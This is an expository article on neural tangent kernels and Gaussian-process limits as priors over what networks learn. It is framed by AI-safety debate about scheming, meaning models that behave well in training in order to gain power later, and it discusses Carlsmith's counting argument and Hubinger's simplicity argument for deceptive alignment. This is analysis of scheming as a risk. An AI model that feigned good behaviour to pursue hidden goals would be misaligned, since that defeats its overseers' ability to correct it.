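# Neural tangent kernels and Gaussian-process limits as models of what neural networks tend to learn

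## What a prior over functions is, and why arguments about scheming need one

Neural tangent kernels and neural network Gaussian processes are mathematical descriptions of neural networks with extremely wide layers. Theorists study them partly to explain an old puzzle. A large network can fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, and nearly all of them give poor answers on new inputs, yet trained networks usually give good ones. Something besides the data must determine which function a network learns. Some writers on AI safety have taken up the same theory because they want to know whether an advanced AI that behaves well in training does so for the reasons its designers intended.

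A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through layers of simple arithmetic units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly the units act on one another. Each setting of the weights gives one function from inputs to outputs. Training starts with random initialisation, which sets every weight to a random number, usually drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, then takes a small batch of examples, computes how the error on them depends on each weight, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Large networks often end with no errors on the training data, but many other functions would also fit that data perfectly. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning method to one function rather than another when both fit the data.

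### The coin at the end of the level

The standard illustration comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, here a network that outputs moves in the game, by adjusting its weights toward moves that earn reward. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

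"Get the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall" all earn the same reward on every training level. To test whether the agent had learned to go to the wall, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. A maze experiment similarly tested colour against shape. An agent trained to reach a yellow line was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time.

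Better data can close such a gap. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins placed anywhere. But this fix requires somebody to think of the missing case. If nobody does, Langosco and colleagues expect the result to depend mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm.

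*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 post that explains kernel theory to AI safety researchers, goes further and attributes the agent's choice purely to the network's prior. A prior describes only what is there before training begins, whereas inductive bias can come from the network's architecture, its initialisation, or SGD itself.

### Counting functions and weighing them

The prior over functions gives the probability, before training, that a network with randomly drawn weights computes each possible function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines it using the map from each weight setting to the function the network computes. Many settings map to the same function, and the prior probability P(f) is the share of random draws that map to the function f.

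Training data turn the prior into a posterior. For a training set S that the network must fit exactly, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, use the textbook rule:

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 if it does not,

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. One could in principle sample from this posterior by drawing random weights over and over and throwing away every network that makes a mistake on S. All the functions that survive fit the data equally well, so any difference in their probabilities comes from the prior.

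A small example shows how this differs from counting functions. Take a single unit with two weights, w₁ and w₂, that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise, and look at its outputs on the inputs (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The unit can produce six of the eight possible labellings of these points, because the other two would need two positive weights with a negative sum, or the reverse. Counting equally gives each of the six a probability of 1/6. If the weights are instead independent Gaussians centred on zero, both are positive a quarter of the time, and the unit outputs 1 on all three inputs. Both are negative another quarter of the time, and it outputs 0 on all three. The other four labellings have a probability of 1/8 each. Now add one training example, in which the input (1,0) has the label 1. Three labellings fit it. An equal count gives each of them a probability of 1/3,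 while the posterior under Gaussian weights gives 1/2 to "always 1" and 1/4 to each of the other two.

The discrepancy is much greater in larger networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The measured frequencies followed a curve on which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(128 ln 2 × r), which gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. The researchers could sample only the most common functions, so the full range of probabilities, about 39 orders of magnitude, is an extrapolation.

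Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, show the consequence for learning in the same setting. If 64 of the 128 inputs are used for training, 2⁶⁴ functions fit them perfectly. A learner that picks among those functions with equal probability does no better than chance on the remaining 64 inputs. Real networks do much better than chance when the target function is simple, so SGD does not pick among the functions with equal probability.

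SGD reaches a solution through many small steps, and its probability of arriving at f need not equal f's posterior probability. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call the claim that training samples exactly from the posterior the "strong volume hypothesis", and they think it is likely false for real networks. They find a weaker version reasonable, in which SGD may distort the probabilities within a low-error region of weight space as long as each region's total probability stays proportional to its prior probability.

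### Scheming and the counting argument

Scheming means behaving well in training to gain power later, in the service of a goal the designers did not intend. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists three requirements for it. The model must understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It must care about what happens after the current episode, which is roughly the period over which training pushes it to do well. It must also expect that earning reward now will bring more power later, to itself or to other AIs. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use the standard methods of 2023 to train a goal-directed model that is aware of its situation and somewhat better than human level.

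Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it gets during an episode. A model that values exactly those coins, which Carlsmith calls a training saint, will do well. So will a model that wants the reward itself, or one whose goal happens to correlate with getting coins in training, as "go right" did in the video game. A schemer will also do well, but it might value paperclips over all time, or staples, or happiness. It collects coins because it reasons that doing so will eventually get it what it wants.

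In the counting argument as Carlsmith states it, non-schemers need fairly specific goals to get high reward, while a schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode, provided that scheming is a good strategy. So there are "more" high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers and, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

The claim that there are "more" schemer-like goals is hard to make precise because the space of possible goals looks infinite. Carlsmith grants in a footnote that a count there is only a loose stand-in for a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each set of models. The strict form of the argument also requires SGD to act as if it drew individual models from a uniform distribution, and Carlsmith is not convinced that it does. SGD may favor the less numerous kind of model, just as someone who prefers Mexican food may eat at a Mexican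 restaurant in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, a hundred extra steps of SGD would be enough to offset that ratio if each step could halve the options, and a hundred steps is not many in a large training run.

Carlsmith finds a looser, "hazy" version of the counting argument more convincing. It holds that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless we have a good account of why training would avoid them. The 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects both versions, arguing that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalise.

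A prior over functions would give the argument an exact form. If SGD samples roughly from the posterior, the odds of getting a schemer are

(total P(f) of the schemers that fit the training data) / (total P(f) of the non-schemers that fit it).

Every function in both totals fits the data, so P(S) cancels and the comparison depends only on the prior. A million schemers can have less total probability than one training saint if random weights almost never produce the schemers but often produce the saint. The comparison assumes that a schemer and a saint are different functions, which is true only if they would act differently on some input, such as a real opportunity to seize power.

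### The simplicity argument

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, makes a related case in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* A schemer and an honest model look the same throughout training, so Hubinger argues that inductive bias determines which one training produces, and assumes that this bias favors simple models. Counting models gives a rough measure of simplicity, because the larger a class of models is, the fewer bits it takes to specify a member of it. Hubinger then divides a model into a world model, a planning procedure, and a goal. Any model that succeeds in a demanding environment needs much the same world model and planning procedure, so the comparison depends on the goal. An honest model needs a goal that matches everything its designers want, or at least one that reliably points to it, while a schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal.

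Carlsmith asks what "simple" means here. It could mean the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten as a program in a language such as Python, in which case simplicity depends on the language. It could also mean how many of the network's parameters the algorithm uses. Some people call a hypothesis simpler just because it has a higher prior probability, which makes "simpler models are more likely" true by definition and useless as evidence.

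On the parameter reading, Carlsmith suspects that the schemer's advantage is tiny. Both kinds of model already have to represent concepts such as honesty and reward to understand their situation, and the goal only has to point to one of them. Pointing to one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes at most about 50 bits on average, if the encoding is efficient. At one parameter per bit, a schemer saves no more than 50 parameters, which is a negligible share of a trillion-parameter model's capacity (one twenty-billionth). But under a prior that halves a model's probability for every additional bit, the same saving would favour the schemer by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, to 1. So the simplicity argument, like the counting argument, needs a weighting, and that weighting has to be quantitative.

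Both arguments also compare finished models without accounting for how training reached them. This requires what Hubinger calls low path dependence, meaning that similar training runs converge on much the same model, whatever happened early on. When path dependence is high, a prior over finished functions leaves out part of what determines the outcome. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but considered both plausible.

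### Candidate weightings

Researchers have several formal priors to choose from. The Solomonoff prior favours functions that short programs can compute, but *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* points out that the parity function, which reports whether the number of ones in the input is odd, has a very short program and is hard for networks to learn. *Musings on the Speed Prior* describes a family of priors that penalise the size and depth of a circuit, or combine a program's running time with its length. These priors range over programs or circuits of every size, whereas SGD adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and running time are fixed. Parameter volume, the share of random weight settings that behave like a given model, applies to actual networks but is hard to measure. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the chance of randomly drawing a close match to Pythia 31M, a small trained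 language model, at 1 in 10^360,000,000. The infinite-width limits also start from real architectures, and they don't require sampling. As its layers widen, a random network approaches a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel, which researchers can calculate from the architecture, determines this prior by specifying how strongly the outputs at any two inputs vary together. Mingard and colleagues used such a process to estimate the posterior for networks of ordinary size. The neural tangent kernel plays a similar role in training, since it determines how a training step on one input changes the output at another.

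Researchers disagree about how well these limits describe trained networks. Mingard and colleagues hold that the prior at initialisation largely determines what a network learns, and that SGD has only a second-order effect. Others argue that a fixed kernel leaves out feature learning, the change in a network's hidden representations during training, which they think explains much of why deep networks work. A third group keeps the kernel but corrects it, either by adding terms for finite width or by recomputing it as the network trains. Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could infer a network's goals from even an accurate prior over functions.

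## How infinite width turns a network into a Gaussian process or a fixed kernel

A wide layer adds up very many small random contributions, and the total is far more predictable than any one of them. As a result, the output of a random network approaches a Gaussian process as its layers widen. Training also becomes predictable, because the kernel that governs it settles to a fixed value.

### One hidden layer

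Consider a network with a single output and one hidden layer of n units. Unit j has a vector of weights wⱼ. It multiplies each coordinate of the input x by the matching weight, adds up the products to get wⱼ·x, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function φ. Here φ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output is

f(x) = √(2/n) × Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x),

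where vⱼ is the output weight of unit j. At initialisation, all the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, analyse this network, which has no biases (constants that most networks add to each sum). The factor √(1/n) keeps the output at an ordinary size as the layer widens, and the 2 makes up for the ReLU zeroing half of what it receives.

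The argument that this network becomes a Gaussian process goes back to Radford Neal in 1994, and Lee, Bahri and colleagues restate it in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017). For one fixed input, the terms vⱼφ(wⱼ·x) are n independent random numbers with the same distribution and a finite variance, so by the central limit theorem their suitably scaled sum approaches a Gaussian as n grows. For several inputs, each unit contributes a list of numbers, one for each input. The lists from different units are independent, so the multidimensional version of the theorem makes the outputs jointly Gaussian in the limit. Because this holds for every finite set of inputs, the limit is a Gaussian process.

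The mean of this process is zero, because each vⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. What remains is the covariance, the average product of the outputs at two inputs. Products that involve two different units average to zero, and the n products that involve a single unit are all alike, so

K(x, x') = 2 × average of φ(w·x) φ(w·x') over random w.

This is the NNGP kernel, where NNGP stands for neural network Gaussian process. For inputs of length 1 it depends only on the cosine u of the angle between them, and it has a closed form that Cho and Saul worked out in 2009:

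k₀(u) = (π − arccos u)/π

k₁(u) = u k₀(u) + √(1 − u²)/π

K(x, x') = k₁(u)

The function k₀ is twice the probability that a random unit is active (has a positive sum) on both inputs. Identical inputs have u = 1 and k₁ = 1, so every output has variance 1. Opposite inputs have u = −1 and k₁ = 0, because no unit is active on both.

We can check the formula by hand for perpendicular inputs, where u = 0. The sums w·x and w·x' are then independent standard Gaussians, and the positive part of a standard Gaussian averages 1/√(2π). Twice the product of these two averages is 1/π, or about 0.318. Both outputs have variance 1, so this is also their correlation. Two Gaussian variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. Since arccos(0.318) is about 1.247, a random network of this kind gives two perpendicular inputs the same sign about 60.3% of the time.

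If the sign of the output is the label, this is a small prior over functions. The labellings "both positive" and "both negative" each have probability 30.2%, and the two mixed labellings each have 19.8%. A uniform prior would give each of the four 25%, as would a single unit with no hidden layer, because its outputs at (1,0) and (0,1) are its two independent weights. Matching labels are more likely in the network with a hidden layer because its ReLU units never take negative values.

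### Deeper networks

In a deeper network, each unit of the second hidden layer receives a weighted sum of the first layer's values. If the first layer is infinitely wide, that sum is a Gaussian process for the reason just given, and the argument can start again one layer up. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, write the resulting recursion as

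Kˡ(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² × average of φ(z) φ(z'),

where z and z' are jointly Gaussian with the covariances that Kˡ⁻¹ gives them, and σ_b² and σ_w² set the variances of the biases and weights. The actual variance of each weight is σ_w² divided by the number of units feeding into it. With no biases, ReLU units and σ_w² = 2, each further layer simply applies k₁ to the previous correlation. Perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0.318 after one hidden layer, k₁(0.318) = 0.494 after two, and 0.605 after three.

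This derivation has a gap because, at any finite width, the first layer's sums are only approximately Gaussian, and the second layer's units are not quite independent, since they all depend on the same first layer. Lee, Bahri and colleagues avoid the problem in their main derivation by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the speed at which one layer approaches its limit could affect the next, and they prove the result for layers that widen together, possibly at different rates. Their proof requires the nonlinearity φ to satisfy |φ(z)| ≤ c + m|z| for some constants c and m, as the ReLU and other common nonlinearities do. This condition excludes, for example, a function that turns a Gaussian variable into one with no defined mean, to which the central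 limit theorem does not apply.

The result also extends beyond fully connected networks. Bahri and colleagues describe versions for convolutional layers, which image networks use, and attention layers, which language models use. Each architecture has its own recursion and therefore its own prior.

### Conditioning the process on data

Once the prior is a Gaussian process, Bayesian inference needs only linear algebra. Suppose there are m training inputs with target values y, and let K be the m × m table of kernel values between them. For a new input x*, let k* be the list of kernel values between x* and the training inputs. If the targets contain Gaussian noise of variance s², the posterior at x* is Gaussian with

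mean = k*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

variance = K(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k*,

where I is the identity matrix. Setting s² to zero requires the function to pass exactly through the data. The mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, with one weight for each training point. The variance starts at its prior value and falls by an amount that depends on where the training inputs lie but not on their targets. Nobody has to train a network, or even build one, to get these numbers.

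A small example shows the calculation. Put two training inputs on the unit circle, one at 0° with target +1 and one at 90° with target −1, and predict the output at 30°. The new input is 30° from the first training input and 60° from the second, so the kernel values are

k₁(cos 30°) = 0.866 × 5/6 + 0.5/π = 0.722 + 0.159 = 0.881

k₁(cos 60°) = 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.866/π = 0.333 + 0.276 = 0.609.

The table K has 1 on its diagonal and 0.318 off it. Since the targets are +1 and −1, the two training points get weights a and −a, and fitting the first target requires a(1 − 0.318) = 1, so a = 1.467. The posterior mean at 30° is then 1.467 × (0.881 − 0.609) = 0.399. The same table gives a posterior variance of 0.104, or a standard deviation of 0.322. The output at 30° is therefore positive with probability of about 89%.

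That figure depends on what counts as fitting the data. The formulas above require outputs of exactly +1 and −1. Mingard and colleagues' rule for classifiers requires only the right labels, so it also keeps networks whose outputs barely have the right sign. If the output only has to be positive at 0° and negative at 90°, the same Gaussian process gives a positive output at 30° with probability 67%. Lee, Bahri and colleagues treat classification as regression on numerical labels, partly because regression has this exact solution.

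### What one training step does elsewhere

So far nothing has been trained. To study training, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, followed the function that the network computes instead of its weights. Collect all the weights into one long list θ, and let ∇f(x) be the list of derivatives of the output at x with respect to each weight. If the weights change by a small amount Δθ, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the change in the output at another input x':

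change in f(x') ≈ ∇f(x') · Δθ.

Gradient descent on the squared error ½(f(x) − y)² at a training input x uses the step Δθ = −η (f(x) − y) ∇f(x), where η is the learning rate. Substituting this gives

change in f(x') ≈ −η (f(x) − y) × Θ(x, x'), with Θ(x, x') = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x').

Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. The larger Θ(x, x') is, the further a step that corrects the output at x moves the output at x' in the same direction, and if it is zero, the output at x' does not change.

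For the network with one hidden layer, the kernel has a part from each layer of weights. The derivative with respect to the output weight vⱼ is √(2/n) φ(wⱼ·x). Multiplying the derivatives at x and x' and adding over the units gives an average that tends to k₁(u), the NNGP kernel again. The derivative with respect to the vector wⱼ is √(2/n) vⱼ x if unit j is active on x, and zero otherwise. Only the units that are active on both inputs contribute to the product, each by (2/n)vⱼ² times x·x'. Since vⱼ² averages 1 and x·x' equals u, this part tends to u k₀(u). Hence

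Θ(x, x') = k₁(u) + u k₀(u).

An input has a kernel value of 2 with itself and 0.318 with a perpendicular input. So if a small training step on one input raises its output by 0.1, it raises the output for a perpendicular input by about 0.016. For an input 30° away, the kernel value is 0.881 + 0.722 = 1.603, so the same step raises the output by 0.080.

The NTK of a deeper network also has to be computed recursively. Jacot and colleagues obtain each layer's NTK by multiplying the NTK of the layer below by the average product of the slopes of φ at the two inputs, then adding the new layer's NNGP kernel. In the bias-free ReLU case, the multiplier is k₀ of the previous layer's correlation. With two hidden layers, the NTK of two perpendicular inputs is therefore 0.494 + 0.318 × 0.603 = 0.686, and the NTK of an input with itself is 3.

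### Why the kernel stops moving

In a finite-width network, the NTK depends on the random starting weights and changes as training changes those weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit, the NTK at initialisation approaches a fixed value that depends only on the architecture and the initial variances, and stays at that value throughout training. It approaches a fixed value at initialisation because it is an average over many units, so the law of large numbers applies.

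A rough count for one hidden layer of n units shows why the kernel hardly changes during training. The derivative of the output with respect to any single weight is of order 1/√n, so training moves each weight by an amount of order 1/√n. Multiplying the two, each weight's movement changes the output by an amount of order 1/n. There are of order n weights, so together they change the output by an amount of order 1, which is enough to fit the data. But the kernel is an average over units that have each hardly changed, so it hardly changes either. In this lazy regime, the network learns while its hidden representations stay almost fixed.

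Jacot and colleagues computed the kernel of networks with three hidden layers for ten random initialisations at widths of 500 and 10,000, then again after 200 training steps. At width 500 the kernel varied between initialisations and grew visibly during training, while at width 10,000 it varied less and stayed almost fixed.

### Training as kernel regression

With a constant kernel, the whole of training has an exact solution. Let the learning rate shrink so that training becomes a continuous process, which theorists call gradient flow, and measure time t so that the learning rate drops out. With squared error added up over the training set, the output at any input x changes at the rate

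df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

Every training error pulls on the output at x, in proportion to the kernel. The equation is linear. If X stands for the training inputs and Θ without arguments for the table of kernel values between them, its solution is

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−Θt)) (y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the function that the network computed before training. The exponential shrinks the training errors at different speeds, which the eigenvalues of the kernel determine. As t grows it disappears, leaving

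f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

The trained network is its random starting function f₀ plus a correction, determined by the kernel, that makes it fit the data. The starting function averages to zero over random starts, so the average trained network is Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ y. This is the formula for kernel regression without regularisation, and it has the same form as the posterior mean of a Gaussian process, with Θ in place of K.

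For the two-point example, the NTK between the new input and the training inputs is

at 30°: 0.881 + 0.866 × 5/6 = 0.881 + 0.722 = 1.603

at 60°: 0.609 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.609 + 0.333 = 0.942.

The table of kernel values for the training points has 2 on the diagonal and 0.318 elsewhere, so a(2 − 0.318) = 1 and a = 0.595. The average prediction at 30° is 0.595 × (1.603 − 0.942) = 0.393, compared with 0.399 for the NNGP. Stopping training early, at t = 1, gives a smaller average prediction of 0.393 × (1 − e^(−1.682)) = 0.320.

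*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes the same result in terms of weights. Throughout training, a sufficiently wide network behaves like its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights. This expansion is linear in the weights but not in the inputs, so the network can still learn nonlinear functions. The initial gradients act as fixed features, and training only changes how much each one contributes.

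### Trained networks are not posterior samples

The two limits agree closely on the average prediction in this example, but they answer different questions. The NNGP posterior describes random networks that happen to fit the data. The NTK solution describes where gradient descent takes a random network that did not fit the data to begin with. Written out, an infinitely wide network trained on the two points ends up with

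f_∞(30°) = f₀(30°) + 0.7452 × (1 − f₀(0°)) + 0.3526 × (−1 − f₀(90°)).

The random starting function f₀ still affects the network's output after training. Its effects cancel at the training points, so every trained network gives exactly +1 at 0° and −1 at 90°, but they don't fully cancel at 30°. Since f₀ is a draw from the NNGP, the output at 30° varies across initializations as a Gaussian with variance 0.1047.

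The NNGP posterior has the same structure with slightly different coefficients, 0.7645 and 0.3657. These minimise the variance at 30°, leaving 0.1040. Gradient descent uses the NTK's coefficients, which don't minimise the variance when the starting function is drawn from the NNGP. Its results therefore spread slightly more widely than the posterior and centre on a slightly different value.

Jacot and colleagues note that the average trained network equals the most probable function under a Gaussian-process prior whose kernel is the NTK. This suggests another Bayesian reading, in which the NTK itself serves as the prior. It gives the right mean, but the wrong spread:

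| Distribution of the output at 30° | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of a positive output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior, NNGP prior | 0.399 | 0.322 | 89.2% |
| Networks trained by gradient descent | 0.393 | 0.324 | 88.8% |
| Bayesian posterior, NTK prior | 0.393 | 0.688 | 71.6% |

Some of the gap in the last row arises because this NTK gives each output a prior variance of 2 instead of 1. Halving the kernel doesn't change the mean but reduces the standard deviation to 0.487, which is still well above the spread of the trained networks.

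He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trace the mismatch to the start of training. Every layer contributes to the NTK, but the covariance of the random starting function is the NNGP kernel, which matches only the last layer's contribution. To make up the difference, they add a second, untrained random function to each network. Its covariance is the part of the NTK that comes from the earlier layers, u k₀(u) in the example. With this change, an ensemble of infinitely wide networks does sample from the posterior with the NTK as prior, and they prove that its predictions are more conservative than those of an ordinary ensemble.

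If gradient descent adjusts only the output weights, the earlier layers contribute nothing to the NTK and the two kernels coincide. The trained networks are then exact samples from the NNGP posterior. The kernels also agree, up to a constant factor, in a network with no biases whose φ is the identity, which makes the network linear in its inputs. Lee, Xiao and colleagues conclude that outside such cases, gradient descent in the infinite-width limit does not sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model. They also compared the formulas with 100 real networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, trained on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the networks' outputs followed the NTK solution throughout training. The NNGP posterior was similar to the distribution of final outputs but noticeably different.

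The strong volume hypothesis, which Scherlis and Belrose doubt, is therefore false for infinitely wide networks trained in the ordinary way, and the odds of getting a schemer are not exactly a ratio of prior probabilities. The error is less than half a percentage point in the example with two training points, but we can't infer from that how large it would be on a realistic task. Anyone who uses the infinite-width theory as a prior has to choose between the NNGP, which gives the probability that random weights compute a function, and the NTK together with the NNGP, which gives the probability that gradient descent ends at that function.

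### What the theorems assume

The theorems hold the number of layers and the training set fixed while the width goes to infinity. A real network has a finite width, so how well the limit describes it depends on how large that width is relative to quantities such as the depth and the training set size. Bahri and colleagues calculate the effect of depth for a random network without nonlinearities. With l hidden layers of width n, the average fourth power of an output is (1 + 2/n)ˡ times the Gaussian value. That is about 22% above the Gaussian value for ten layers of width 100, and about 2% above it for ten layers of width 1,000. Letting the depth go to infinity after the width does not help, because the kernel then no longer reflects which training example a new input resembles. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) shows that, for ReLU networks with biases, the suitably normalised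 kernel takes the same value for every pair of distinct inputs in this limit.

Dataset size matters in a similar way. Lee, Xiao and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linear approximation grows with the number of training examples, and that increasing the width can compensate. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, treat the NNGP as the theory of networks with many neurons and limited data. If data and width grow in proportion, the kernel starts to adapt to the training targets, and the Gaussian process needs correcting.

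In their theorem, Lee, Xiao and colleagues also assume gradient descent on the whole training set, with a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the table of NTK values. In the two-point example these are 1.682 and 2.318, so the learning rate must be below 0.5. The smallest eigenvalue must be positive, which rules out training sets that the kernel cannot fit. Then, as the width n grows, the distance between the network's output and its linear approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, however long training lasts. The theorem does not cover SGD, which uses small batches, although in their experiments the approximation also worked for networks trained on batches of eight images.

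The exact solution requires squared error as well. Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as confidence in the right answer grows, so the outputs have no target value to settle at and some grow indefinitely. Lee, Xiao and colleagues found that the linear approximation can become much worse late in such training. The original proof by Jacot and colleagues also requires φ to be smooth, which excludes the ReLU, but they did not think this condition was essential and used ReLU networks in their own experiments.

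Whether the kernel stays constant also depends on how the weights are scaled. The factor of 1/√n in front of each sum, called the NTK parameterisation, keeps the output finite while making each weight's movement negligible. Many practitioners instead build the factor into the initial weights. This standard parameterisation gives the same Gaussian process at initialisation, and Bahri and colleagues explain that it leads to the same fixed-kernel limit if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Other scalings give infinitely wide networks whose hidden representations change during training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) states that the initial weight scale, learning rate and width together determine whether a wide network trains in the lazy or the rich regime, and that networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit.

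## Which functions the infinite-width priors favour

In both infinite-width limits, a kernel determines which functions a network favours. Theorists identify these functions by splitting the kernel into eigenfunctions, basic patterns that combine to give any labelling of the inputs. Random networks often produce labellings made mostly of patterns with large eigenvalues, and gradient descent learns these labellings quickly.

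### Splitting a kernel into patterns

Let K be the table of kernel values between m inputs. A list v of m numbers, one for each input, is an eigenfunction if multiplying it by the table only rescales it, so that Kv = λv. The factor λ is its eigenvalue. A kernel table always has m eigenfunctions at right angles to one another, each of which can have length 1. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, write a random draw from the Gaussian process as

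f = √λ₁ ω₁v₁ + √λ₂ ω₂v₂ + … + √λₘ ωₘvₘ,

where the ωᵢ are independent standard Gaussians. Each eigenvalue is therefore the variance of random networks along one pattern. The log density of a particular list of outputs y is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y + constant = −½ (a₁²/λ₁ + … + aₘ²/λₘ) + constant,

where aᵢ = vᵢ·y is the amount of pattern i in the list. If every output is +1 or −1, the squares aᵢ² always add up to m, so the density is highest for labellings that concentrate on patterns with large eigenvalues. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* uses this formula, with the NTK as K, as an explicit prior for a neural network.

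Under gradient flow, the error along pattern i shrinks in proportion to e^(−λᵢt), where λᵢ is the NTK eigenvalue for that pattern. A pattern with twice the eigenvalue therefore takes half as long to learn.

### All sixteen labellings of four inputs

The smallest useful case has two coordinates that can each be 1 or −1, which gives the four inputs (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1). For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, the NNGP kernel can be scaled so that the output at each input has variance 1. Inputs that differ in one coordinate are perpendicular, and their outputs have a correlation of 1/π. The outputs at opposite inputs are uncorrelated.

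Each eigenvalue is the sum of a row of the table, with an entry subtracted where the pattern's value differs from its value at the row's input. The constant pattern has the same value at both neighbours as at the input, so its eigenvalue is 1 + 2/π, or 1.637. A single coordinate, such as x₁, has the same value at one neighbour and the opposite value at the other, so their entries cancel and leave 1. Parity, which here is the product x₁x₂, has the opposite value at both neighbours, so its eigenvalue is 1 − 2/π, or 0.363.

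A labelling that consists of one pattern has log density −2/λ, up to the additive constant. This is −1.22 for a constant labelling, −2 for a single coordinate and −5.50 for parity. In the remaining eight labellings, one input has a different label from the other three, as in logical AND, and all four patterns are mixed equally. Integrating the Gaussian density over each combination of signs also gives the probability that a random network produces that labelling, regardless of the size of its outputs.

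| Labelling | How many | Density relative to a single coordinate | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 2.18 | 12.0% |
| Single coordinate | 4 | 1 | 6.8% |
| One input differs (such as AND) | 8 | 0.51 | 5.7% |
| Parity | 2 | 0.03 | 1.7% |

A uniform prior would give each labelling 6.25%. Parity does much worse on density than on probability because the density is evaluated at outputs of exactly +1 and −1, and most random networks that compute parity have small outputs.

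This preference affects predictions on unseen inputs. Suppose the training labels are +1 at (1,1) and −1 at (1,−1) and (−1,1). Only AND and parity fit these labels, and they differ at the fourth input, (−1,−1). Among random networks that fit all three labels, 77% compute AND, so a learner that samples from this posterior will usually get the fourth input wrong if the true function is parity.

The NTK of the same network favours the same patterns less strongly, with eigenvalues of 2.637, 2 and 1.363. When gradient flow trains the network on all four inputs, 99% of the error is gone by t = 1.75 for the constant pattern, 2.30 for a single coordinate and 3.38 for parity. If only the output weights are trained, the NNGP kernel determines the speed, and the times are 2.81, 4.61 and 12.67.

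Yang and Salman prove that these patterns carry over to any number d of ±1 coordinates. For a fully connected network, the eigenfunctions of both kernels are products of coordinates, and the eigenvalue depends only on the product's degree, the number of coordinates it contains. When d is large, the eigenvalue of a degree-k product is roughly proportional to 1/dᵏ. With 100 coordinates, adding one more to the product makes the eigenvalue roughly 100 times smaller.

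Ranking functions by program length gives a different order from ranking them by eigenvalue. A program for parity is short and hardly gets longer as the number of coordinates grows. But in the network with one hidden layer, parity's eigenvalue is 36% of a single coordinate's when parity is taken over two coordinates, and about 2% when it is taken over four.

### What random networks compute

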